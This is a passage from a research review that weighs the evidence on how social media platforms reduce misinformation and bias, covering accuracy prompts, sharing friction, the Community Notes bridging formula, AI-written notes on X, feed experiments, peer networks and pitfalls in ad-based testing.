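Nearly all the early research took place in the United States. For *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024) recruited people through Facebook ads and surveyed them with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Participants saw real and false posts about preventing or treating COVID-19 and said whether they would share each one publicly or privately.

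The trial had two stages. In the first, 4,761 people received one of 40 combinations of messages and labels, and an algorithm gradually assigned more people to those that seemed to work. The researchers then compared the most promising ones in a new group of 10,531 people:

| | Change in intentions to share false posts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | −2.3 points | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Facebook's tips for spotting misinformation | −2.0 points | −4.1 to +0.2 |
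| Fact-check labels on false posts | −0.6 points | −2.8 to +1.6 |
| Related articles beside false posts | +0.8 points | −1.4 to +3.0 |

Without any intervention, people intended to share 46.6 per cent of the false posts. The accuracy prompt reduced this figure by 4.9 per cent and did not significantly change their intentions to share true posts.

Offer-Westort and colleagues conclude that prompts work better than the labels that platforms use, but the difference is less certain than they suggest. The range of estimated effects for fact-check labels includes a reduction as large as the prompt's, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the labels. The tips did about as well as the prompt, although their effect was not statistically significant.

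The researchers also used the first stage to predict which people would benefit more from the prompt and which from the tips. In the second stage, matching people to the predicted option would have reduced intentions to share false information by 3.3 points, or 7 per cent. The people matched to the prompt were, on average, more digitally literate. This fits the formula, because a reminder to consider accuracy helps only people who can already judge it, and the rest need advice on how to do so. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and all the results concern what people told a chatbot they would do.

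### What people share on real platforms

Pennycook and colleagues ran an early field test on Twitter with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as highly untrustworthy. Accounts with names such as "CookingBot" sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. The researchers randomised the date of the message, then compared users who had just received it with those who had not yet received it.

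Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources that people shared rose by 4.8 per cent, counting only days when they would have shared news. Counting all days, it rose by 2.1 per cent, from about 0.34 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, Fox News scored 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The researchers realised afterwards that none of their planned analyses would give a valid estimate, so they ran 192 alternatives. Of these, 82 per cent showed a significant improvement. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of method, but the change was small and the test lasted only a day.

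#### Facebook

Private messages from strangers are not a practical way to reach a whole population. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, used ordinary ads in the largest field test so far. The paper was still a preprint when Glauser (2026) cited it in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

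A team at Meta, Facebook's owner, ran the Facebook trial on 33 million Americans in January and February 2023. Half saw an average of 3.2 accuracy ads over three weeks, while the other half saw standard ads in the same places. The accuracy ads included tips for thinking before sharing, a nine-second video, a question about how important accuracy was, and a message that 88 per cent of Americans thought it important for news to be accurate.

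The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it. In the hour after the first ad, 1.8 per cent fewer people shared any misinformation than in the control group. Among people who had shared some in the week before the trial, the reduction was 2.6 per cent. The ads had no significant effect on everyone else, who shared little misinformation anyway.

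Those percentages don't show how many people Facebook had to reach. The preprint reports the effect on recent sharers as 5.70 "basis points". A basis point is one in 10,000, but the methods section says that the researchers multiplied their results by 100,000. The counts in the supplement settle which is right:

| Recent sharers | Number of people | Shared misinformation in the next hour | Share |
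|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ads | 1,064,781 | 23,318 | 2.190% |
| Accuracy ads | 1,063,530 | 22,684 | 2.133% |

The difference is 0.057 percentage points, or 5.7 in 10,000, so Facebook had to prompt about 1,750 recent sharers (1 ÷ 0.00057) to prevent one from sharing misinformation in that hour. If the difference had been 5.7 in 100,000, it would have had to prompt about 17,500. For the whole sample, most of whom had shared nothing false, the number of people prompted for each one prevented from sharing misinformation is about 26,000.

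Even that one person may have shared something false later. Over the full three weeks, Lin and colleagues detected no effect on how many people shared misinformation or on how many such posts they shared. In both groups, nearly three-quarters of the recent sharers shared at least one flagged post during that time.

The ads seemed to make people think about accuracy. In a survey after the campaign, people who had seen them were one to three percentage points more likely to remember considering the accuracy of posts on Facebook. However, only about 2 per cent of people answer such surveys.

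The trial also leaves some doubt about whether people shared less of other things. Misinformation posts fell by 3.0 per cent and other posts by 0.6 per cent, though the smaller fall could easily have been chance. If it were real, and people shared 20 other posts for every misinformation post, the ads would have prevented four times as many other posts as misinformation posts.

#### Twitter

If the effect of one ad disappears quickly, more frequent ads might help. Between October 2021 and April 2022, the academic members of the team ran campaigns on Twitter that showed people about three accuracy ads a day for eight to 22 days. They rotated 50 silent videos to make people less likely to tune them out.

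Three of the experiments covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state", or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccine rules. People assigned to see the ads shared 3.7 per cent less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60 per cent of them saw any ads, and among those who did, sharing of this content fell by an estimated 6.3 per cent. The effect didn't fade during the campaigns.

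"Low-quality content" is a rough measure. In the two American experiments it meant links to news sites with poor ratings, although such sites also publish true stories. In the Canadian experiment it meant protest hashtags, including one that called on Justin Trudeau, the prime minister, to resign. That call is an opinion, so an accuracy reminder gives people no obvious reason to stop sharing it. When Lin and colleagues instead counted links to low-quality sites in all three experiments, the overall reduction was smaller, at about 2.4 per cent, but still statistically significant.

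The ads also did not significantly change the proportion of low-quality links in what people shared. The researchers had planned to report this measure, but later decided it was better to compare the numbers of low-quality and other posts directly. In that comparison, low-quality posts fell significantly more than others.

A fourth experiment covered 81,290 less active users who had not shared low-quality links recently. The ads had no significant effect on them, and when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the reduction was 0.8 per cent and no longer significant. They decided how to combine the experiments only after collecting the data, so their choice to separate the fourth needs justifying. The Facebook trial supports that choice, since its ads also had no effect on people who hadn't recently shared misinformation. Both trials suggest aiming prompts at recent sharers, although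 singling them out raises questions of fairness.

Neither trial settled whether prompts fail with conservatives, a claim Rathje, Roozenbeek and co-authors had made in a 2022 letter. On Twitter, the effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. In the surveys, the effect was reliably weaker among Republicans only in samples from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

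Lin and colleagues think small effects could spread, because when one person doesn't share a false post, their followers can't pass it on. Lin told Glauser that prompts designed to reach more people for longer might work much better. Both ideas are plausible, but these trials didn't test them. The evidence so far supports a small effect that lasts only while people keep seeing the ads.

Warnings on particular posts appear to work better than accuracy prompts. Glauser describes an experiment with over 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' labels reduced sharing of false headlines by about 25 per cent. That may not hold everywhere, given the weak results for labels in Kenya and Nigeria. Someone also has to check each post before it can be labelled. Prompts can reach people before then, which is the main argument for using both.

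### Adding a step before people post

Another approach is to add friction, such as a delay before sharing. In the formula, a delay alone lowers *U* by the same small amount for every post, so it should discourage people from sharing anything they were only mildly interested in, whether true or false. To improve discernment, the extra step also has to make people think about something that separates good posts from bad ones.

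One way to prompt people to consider accuracy is to ask them to vouch for a story's accuracy before they share it. *I Think This News Is Accurate* found that this reduced sharing of fake news and increased sharing of real news. *Self-certification* (2024) proposes a related method. Both go further than a general reminder because they apply to the post the person is about to share. But people who believe a false story can still honestly vouch for it.

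Platforms have tried several other forms of friction, and the best-known results come from the companies themselves.

In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company said that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt. That figure doesn't show whether people read the articles they opened or shared fewer false stories. A reader may also open a false article and find it convincing.

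**Revising hostile replies.** Twitter also used software to detect replies that might be offensive and asked the writer to reconsider. In 2021 it reported that 34 per cent of people who saw this prompt revised the reply or didn't send it. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes people who would have changed their minds anyway. A randomised experiment on Twitter, published in 2022 by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, gives a better estimate. Users who received prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than those who didn't. Twitter employees also took part in that research, which measured hostility, not misinformation or biased judgment.

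**Warning about unverified videos.** In 2021 TikTok began labelling some videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not verify. Anyone who tried to share one had to confirm that they still wanted to. Irrational Labs, which worked on the design, says that its prompts reduced the spread of misinformation by 24 per cent. TikTok gave the same figure for shares of the labelled videos. Irrational Labs's wording overstates the result, because an unverified video may turn out to be true.

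The TikTok figure also isn't comparable with the 2.6 per cent from Facebook's accuracy ads. TikTok's warning named a particular video and appeared just as the person was about to share it, while Facebook's ads gave a general reminder that could come long before the person shared anything. Pennycook and Rand also warn that when only some false posts carry a label like TikTok's, people may assume that somebody has checked the rest.

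#### Nextdoor's form against racial profiling

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, added friction to its reporting process to counter racial bias in how users judged other people. In 2015 residents of Oakland, California, complained that users were reporting Black people as suspicious when they were doing nothing unusual. The company consulted Jennifer Eberhardt, a Stanford psychologist who studies racial bias, and redesigned its form for reporting crime and safety concerns.

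The new form included a question about what the person had done that seemed suspicious. Users who mentioned race also had to give other details, such as clothing or hair, so they couldn't post a report that said only "Black man near the school." The questions were meant to make users notice when race was their only reason for concern.

Nextdoor reported that the change reduced racial profiling in posts by 75 per cent. That is far larger than any effect of an accuracy prompt on a real platform, but it comes from the company's own count, and classifying a post as racial profiling requires judgment. The figure also covers only what people posted. Some users may have realised they had nothing to report, while others may have given up on the longer form or called the police instead.

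A determined user could also meet the requirement without thinking any differently. "Black man in a grey hoodie and white trainers near the school" has enough detail for the form but describes nothing suspicious. A stronger test would introduce the form in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compare how often residents there reported people of different races for the same behaviour. It would also check whether they still reported real crimes, since a form that just discouraged posting would reduce profiling too.

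## Changing what people see: user-written notes, feeds and peer networks

Prompts and extra steps leave users to judge for themselves whether a post is sound. Other methods change the information users see. A platform can add a note to a misleading post, change the mix of posts in the feed, or show people how others answered the same question. These changes can work without teaching users a skill. The research on notes concerns misinformation, and most feed experiments measure political feelings or choice of news. Only the peer-network experiments measure biased judgment directly.

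### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers called contributors write notes on X and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple vote would favour whichever political side had more raters. An early version required 84 per cent of ratings to be favourable, but an organised group could still reach that threshold. The present method, known as "bridging", identifies notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

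Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which they developed at Twitter. (Birdwatch was the system's first name.) It treats each rating as a number from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful) and predicts it by adding four parts:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how much more or less generous this rater is. The factors are positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right. The product of the rater's and note's factors is positive if they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note intercept, which is the note's score, is the helpfulness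 that remains after the model has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. X shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the note's factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass some further checks.

In this invented example, two notes each have 40 ratings, 32 of them "helpful". The overall mean is 0.2, and every rater has an intercept of 0 and a position of either +1 or −1 on the scale.

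| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 32 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Broadly supported note | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.6 |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for raters on the +1 side and 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the others, which matches the actual ratings. The model therefore attributes much of the note's support to shared viewpoint, and the note's intercept of 0.3 is below the 0.40 threshold for X to show it. Another thousand supporters from the same side would not lift it over that threshold. The second note has the same share of helpful ratings, but viewpoint explains none of them, so it passes.

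The real calculation is stricter because it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. When only like-minded people have rated a note, the model therefore attributes most of their approval to their viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 40 real ratings, the penalty multiplies the intercepts by 40/49, giving about 0.24 and 0.49, so the second note still passes. It would have scored 0.32 after only ten ratings, and it would need 18 to reach 0.40.

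Many decent notes never get enough ratings to pass. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met the other main conditions but not the intercept threshold. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. Among those old enough to follow up, 44 per cent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

The formula subtracts the effect of viewpoint from the total, but it doesn't make raters less biased. Wojcik and colleagues cite research showing that contributors tend to rate notes and posts from the other side of politics. The formula also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a false note could pass if it appealed to both sides, and a true one could fail if it offended one side.

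### What happens after a note appears

In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues showed some people a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. Notes that scored well under the model made people 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes made no significant difference to whether people rated the tweet as "accurate". The researchers suspect that people can accept that a claim is wrong and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. For example, someone might accept that a minister never spent £10,000 on lunch but still think the tweet was right to suggest that ministers waste money.

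The company also ran a randomised experiment on Twitter itself. Users who saw notes on tweets were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet them than users who saw the same tweets without notes.

Independent researchers can't randomise notes, so they compare posts with and without them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) estimated how each post would have spread without its note by combining the records of similar posts that had no visible note. From March to June 2023, notes reduced later reposts by 46.1 per cent and later likes by 44.1 per cent, with a smaller reduction in views.

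In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 237,000 posts minute by minute for 36 hours each. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and compared how reposting changed in each group. The published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, puts the average reduction in reposting at 61.2 per cent.

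That is larger than the figure from Slaughter and colleagues, but the periods differ. For the four months that both teams studied, Chuai's monthly estimates ranged from 45.6 to 55.2 per cent, so the two methods give similar estimates for the same months. In the 2024 version, the effect also grew from about 25 per cent in the system's first month to about 70 per cent after 21 months. Neither method can completely rule out that posts whose notes gain agreement differ from the rest, perhaps because they are more plainly false.

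#### Most of the audience has already gone

These percentages cover only what happens after the note appears. In the 2024 version, half of the reposts a noted post received in its first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Laprevotte cites research suggesting that roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened by then.

Suppose a misleading post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them come before the note appears. If the note prevents 61.2 per cent of the remaining 200, it stops about 122 reposts. Total reposts fall by only about 12 per cent, even though the note worked well once it appeared.

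Most misleading posts don't get even that benefit. About 10 per cent of proposed notes became visible in the data from 2022 to 2024, and Laprevotte gives a recent figure of 9 per cent. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that introducing the system had significantly reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets overall. This can be consistent with the other results, because a large effect that reaches only a few posts, and reaches them late, can be too small to detect across the platform.

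Some proposed notes should stay hidden because they are wrong, unnecessary or written to argue with the author. To judge how many good notes X was failing to publish, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections with the most ratings (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). Its analysts judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published two. The sample is tiny and the verdicts are ISD's own, but the review shows a drawback of requiring agreement, which is that a correction is least likely to appear when the two sides disagree about the facts.

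Notes can also be missing or late in emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which had more than 111 million views in total. Only 10 per cent had a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours, by which time a false claim about an evacuation could already have caused harm. People can also try to get notes on their own posts removed. One influencer with over 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and asked followers to rate the note on the post as unhelpful. Within an hour the note received a surge of bad ratings and disappeared.

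Meta's version, which replaced professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025, has had similar trouble. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reports that Meta had published only 6 per cent of the first 15,000 or so notes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content policies, concludes in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes could improve online discussion if the system has enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It also warns against relying on notes in repressive countries and during crises. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the company was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries but publishing notes only in the United States.

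### Correcting a post without changing its author

A public correction might teach authors to check their facts, or at least embarrass them into being more careful. Some evidence suggests that authors react immediately. In the 2024 data from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, authors deleted 17.3 per cent of posts with visible notes and 9.8 per cent of posts without them. The University of Rochester describes separate research in which authors were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see it.

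People can delete an embarrassing post without changing their minds. For *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (August 2026), Chuai, Renault and colleagues tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction and collected nearly 12 million posts. The comparison group was users whose posts had attracted a proposed note that never became visible.

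Corrected authors posted about as often as before, with an estimated change of −0.1 per cent (range −2.7 to +2.6 per cent). The researchers also used an AI model to classify posts from the four days on either side of the correction. The number of misleading posts changed by +3.8 per cent (range −0.7 to +8.4 per cent), so it may not have changed at all, and any reduction was probably very small. The share of posts that were misleading did not change significantly either.

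The average may hide a bad reaction among the worst offenders. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before the correction posted 10.2 per cent more afterwards. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3 per cent over four weeks. Chuai and colleagues call this rise suggestive, and it was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for multiple comparisons. These users may have felt attacked, or they may have been entering a busy period that the comparison group didn't share.

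So a note can reduce the spread of a false claim and lower readers' belief in it, while the claim's author keeps posting as before. The studies of reposts and deletions did not test whether readers became better at judging posts that had no notes, and they provide no evidence that Community Notes reduces cognitive bias.

### AI note writers

X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them. It authorised AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one that September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the programme from inside the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. Its largest writer, the Community Writer, works roughly like this:

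1. Users request a note on a post, or reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?", addressed to X's chatbot. Posts that attract these signals enter a queue.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. They can decline if the post needs no note or they can't find adequate sources.
3. Other models reject drafts that contributors seem unlikely to approve.
4. Contributors rate the surviving notes, and the usual formula determines which ones appear.
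5. Software watches the ratings, deletes notes that are doing badly, and may try a revised version.

In June 2026 this one writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed. AI writers as a whole have helped raise the daily number of visible notes by 86 per cent since September 2025. Of posts with a visible note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from humans, so AI writers are probably adding notes to many posts that people would not have annotated.

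These measure output and approval, not accuracy. An AI writer may submit more notes as raters approve a larger share of them. If a tenth of its notes succeed (after subtracting those that raters reject), it may submit 50 a day, and if a fifth succeed it may submit 500. This rule discourages careless notes, but it could also favour easy corrections over the contested ones that ISD found missing during the election.

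AI writers also cannot supply the human ratings that the system depends on. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of notes without a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be published. They present the Community Writer as an efficient user of ratings, since it produces 52 per cent of visible notes while using 22 per cent of ratings.

In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The notes became more helpful with feedback, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed them less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. Collaborative Notes mostly covered posts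 that had no other notes, so some of the gap may come from harder or less popular subjects.

#### Asking the chatbot directly

Someone who asks Grok about a post can get an answer while still deciding whether to share the post, without waiting for contributors to agree. But the answer reaches mainly that person and others reading the replies. Nobody has to rate it before it appears, so there is no bridging test to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

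People also choose which posts to question. A Labour supporter who asks the chatbot to check every Conservative claim and no Labour ones could receive accurate answers and still become more one-sided. The research on dialogues and lasting discernment found that conversations with AI can correct a false belief without improving later judgment. But X also uses these questions to direct note writers, which turns some private doubts into public corrections.

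### Changing the mix of posts

User-written notes deal with one post at a time. But if people see mainly their own side's arguments, their feed could mislead them even when every post in it is true. The obvious remedy is to show them fewer posts from people who agree with them.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta ran with 23,377 consenting Facebook users during the 2020 American election. For three months, Facebook showed a random subset of them about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up about 36 per cent of their feeds, compared with 54 per cent in the control group.

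Reducing like-minded posts in people's feeds had no measurable effect on any of eight planned outcomes, which included dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. However, content from sources on the other side rose only from about 21 to 28 per cent of the feed, and much of the rest came from sources without a clear leaning. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Three months during an election may be too short to shift views that people have held for decades, and the trial didn't test whether participants weighed evidence more evenly.

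Targeting hostility may do more than targeting agreement. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers change their feeds without X's cooperation. An AI model scored posts for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for violence against opponents. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

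People who saw less hostility became more than two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in the United States. The result shows that a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about political opponents, but not that their feelings became more accurate. To show that bias fell, researchers would need a standard, such as what the opponents actually believe. A ten-day trial also can't show how long the shifts last once the feed returns to normal.

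*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a 28-day experiment that instead blocked political leaders from people's X feeds during the same election. The paper reports that this reduced both susceptibility to misinformation and sharing from unreliable sources. However, about half the participants dropped out, so those who remained may not represent the original group. The test of written claims also counted only "definitely false" as a correct answer to a false claim. Someone who moved from "probably false" to "definitely false" would therefore score better, even if they had become more certain without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

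The supplement also shows that feeds did not always favour the user's own side. In the control group, 64 per cent of the political content that Democrats saw came from the other side, while a similar share of what Republicans saw came from their own. Giving everyone more opposing material would have made little sense for those Democrats.

#### Encouraging curiosity

Designers can also change what a platform prompts people to do. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) built a small social media app and asked 2,282 American adults to discuss energy and climate on it for 15 minutes. Participants believed they were talking to other users, but the other accounts were AI bots.

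In the control version, the posting box read "What's on your mind?" and posts had a Like button. A second group saw the same layout, but the app was renamed Curio and came with instructions to ask questions. For a third group, the prompt also changed to "What are you curious about?" and a "Thought-provoking" button replaced Like.

The curiosity versions led people to ask more questions and write less hostile posts. They liked and commented less but enjoyed the app about as much and spent as long writing. A platform that earns money from activity might still object to the drop in likes and comments.

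Since the app told people to ask questions, the increase in question marks may partly reflect people following instructions. Questions can also be hostile, although the fall in hostility suggests that most of the new ones were not. The outcome closest to cognitive bias was intellectual humility, people's willingness to recognise that they might be wrong, and participants' own ratings of it did not change significantly. Fifteen minutes with polite bots may be too little to change how people see themselves, or participants may have learned to sound curious without becoming more open to evidence.

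### Helping people choose their news

The news pages people follow contribute to one-sided feeds, but many people do little to choose those pages themselves. In *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025), most participants said the news pages they followed on Facebook came almost entirely from the platform's recommendations and friends' suggestions. These pages were also more politically extreme and less reliable than the mix participants described as ideal.

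The researchers recruited more than 3,000 Facebook users for a five-week experiment. They measured an outlet's slant by the politics of the people who shared its stories, and its reliability by expert ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. Some participants saw a page listing popular outlets from across the range, which reduced friction by letting them follow or unfollow each outlet with one click. Others saw the same page with personalised information about the outlets' slant or reliability. A smaller group received the reliability information without the page.

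| | Political slant of pages followed | Reliability of pages followed |
|---|---|---|
| Page for choosing outlets | Less slanted | No detectable change |
| Page plus reliability information | Less slanted | Up by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Reliability information alone | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Slant fell by an average of 0.24 standard deviations across the versions with the page, about half the difference between people who identified with a party and independents.

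Slant and reliability needed different treatment because participants already had a fair idea of how slanted their news was, but much less idea of how reliable it was. The correlation between their estimates and the measured values was 0.61 for slant and only 0.19 for reliability. They could therefore choose less slanted news as soon as someone made it easy, but they couldn't choose more reliable news until they knew which outlets were reliable. Even then, people who had the information but no convenient page did not change their choices.

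The changes lasted at least four weeks. Following a page more than doubled the chance that a person visited that outlet's website in the next month, so the effect reached beyond Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues also checked whether people were just trying to please them. Reliability still improved in a group who were told that the researchers could no longer see which pages they followed, and were shown how to confirm it.

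This is stronger evidence of a change in real behaviour than most trials of prompts and videos offer, and it weakens the assumption that people follow partisan news because they want to. It doesn't show that participants read the new sources fairly, since a person can follow a newspaper from the other side and note only its mistakes. The organisers also had considerable influence, because participants rarely added outlets that weren't on the list. An organiser who left out one side's most reliable newspapers could steer people while appearing to give them a free choice.

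### Learning from other people's judgments

Experiments by the sociologist Damon Centola and his colleagues suggest that a social network with the right structure can reduce bias, although researchers in this field usually treat social networks as a cause of it.

In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) showed 2,400 Americans a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, but the line rose a little at the end. Nearly 40 per cent of conservatives and about 26 per cent of liberals misread the trend and forecast an increase.

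Some participants then had two chances to revise their forecasts alone. Others revised theirs in networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average forecast of four others but not their names, politics or reasons. By the end, more than 85 per cent of both liberals and conservatives in these networks forecast the correct direction, and the gap between the two groups had disappeared. People who worked alone improved much less.

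Averages alone can't explain this, because a group can converge on a wrong answer. It helps that people nearer the truth tend to revise their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two people guess 10 and 20, an average of 15. After they see each other's guesses, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, to 11, and the second moves halfway towards the first, to 15. Their average is now 13. Neither knew who was right, but the average improved because the more accurate person was more confident and moved less. If the less accurate person had moved less instead, the average would have got worse.

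Political reminders largely removed the effect. In some networks Guilbeault and colleagues displayed the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties, and in others they showed people the politics of the peers whose forecasts they saw. In both cases people learned less from one another and the partisan gap persisted. The logos contained no information about ice, but they seem to have led people to treat a question about a graph as a contest between parties.

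Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021) applied the method to race and gender in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations using clinician peer networks in an experimental setting*. They showed 840 clinicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, with the same symptoms, script and clothes. The clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem and recommended treatment. At first, they were significantly less likely to recommend the care set out in medical guidelines for the Black woman.

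As before, some clinicians reconsidered alone, while others saw the average estimate of anonymous peers. Reconsidering alone did not significantly reduce the disparity. In the networks, recommendations became more accurate for both patients, and by the end they did not differ significantly between the two. Clinicians in each network saw only one patient, so they couldn't have noticed the comparison and adjusted their answers to look fair.

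This experiment uses a clear standard to measure bias in judging people, which is rare among the methods used on social media. But the clinicians revised their advice about the same patient after seeing their colleagues' estimates. The study doesn't show that they would treat the next Black woman with chest pain more fairly on their own, so the benefit may depend on having the network available for each decision.

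Commercial networks lack most of the features that made these experiments work. Everyone in Centola's networks had the same number of connections, whereas a celebrity on X can reach millions of people who have no comparable way to reply. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that when one person has far more connections than the rest, the group's estimate moves towards that person's belief, whether or not it is correct. Users of commercial platforms also choose whom to follow, so they may rarely see a balanced set of opinions. Names, profile pictures and political slogans supply the cues that hindered learning about the sea ice, and likes reward people for pleasing their own side.

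Participants in the experiments also had to commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, and could then change it without embarrassment. A platform could copy this for a news chart by asking readers for a private estimate, showing them the average from a few randomly chosen strangers, and letting them revise it before the comments appear. This would be much harder with the arguments that fill most political feeds, which seldom come down to a number that later proves right or wrong.

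## Delivering and testing a campaign at scale

A platform can redesign its own feed, but a health ministry or charity usually has to buy ads. Sometimes the platform is a partner, as Google was in the European prebunking campaign. Running and testing such a campaign takes six steps:

1. Define the audience, for example Polish adults over 45 or people who follow accounts that spread health rumours.
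2. Buy placements, or persuade the platform to donate them, and tell the platform whether to aim for views, clicks or something else.
3. Randomly assign people to a group that can see the message or a control group that can't.
4. Record who saw it.
5. Measure the same outcome in the same way in both groups.
6. Repeat the message, and keep the control group away from it throughout.

The organiser controls the first two steps but needs the platform's help with most of the rest. The live campaigns described here tried to change how people handled misinformation or what they believed about vaccines, and none measured a cognitive bias.

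### How the auction picks the audience

Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner depends on the bid and on a prediction of how the person will respond (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*). If an advertiser asks Meta to optimize for clicks, an ad about manipulation will go mostly to people who tend to click on that kind of ad, and they may need it least.

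This can ruin a comparison between two ads. Suppose a charity tests a funny video against a serious one, and the platform shows the serious one mainly to keen news readers:

| | Funny video | Serious video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers among keen news readers | 60% | 58% |
| Correct answers among everyone else | 40% | 38% |
| Keen news readers as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Correct answers overall | 44% | 54% |

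The funny video works better with both kinds of viewer, yet it appears ten points worse overall. The charity sees only the bottom row, because the platform doesn't reveal who the keen news readers are. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that platforms have little incentive to fix this. Showing both ads to the same mix of people would mean skipping some of the people most likely to respond, which would cost the platform and its advertisers money. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, also warn that these tests, which marketing researchers increasingly rely on, lack true random assignment.

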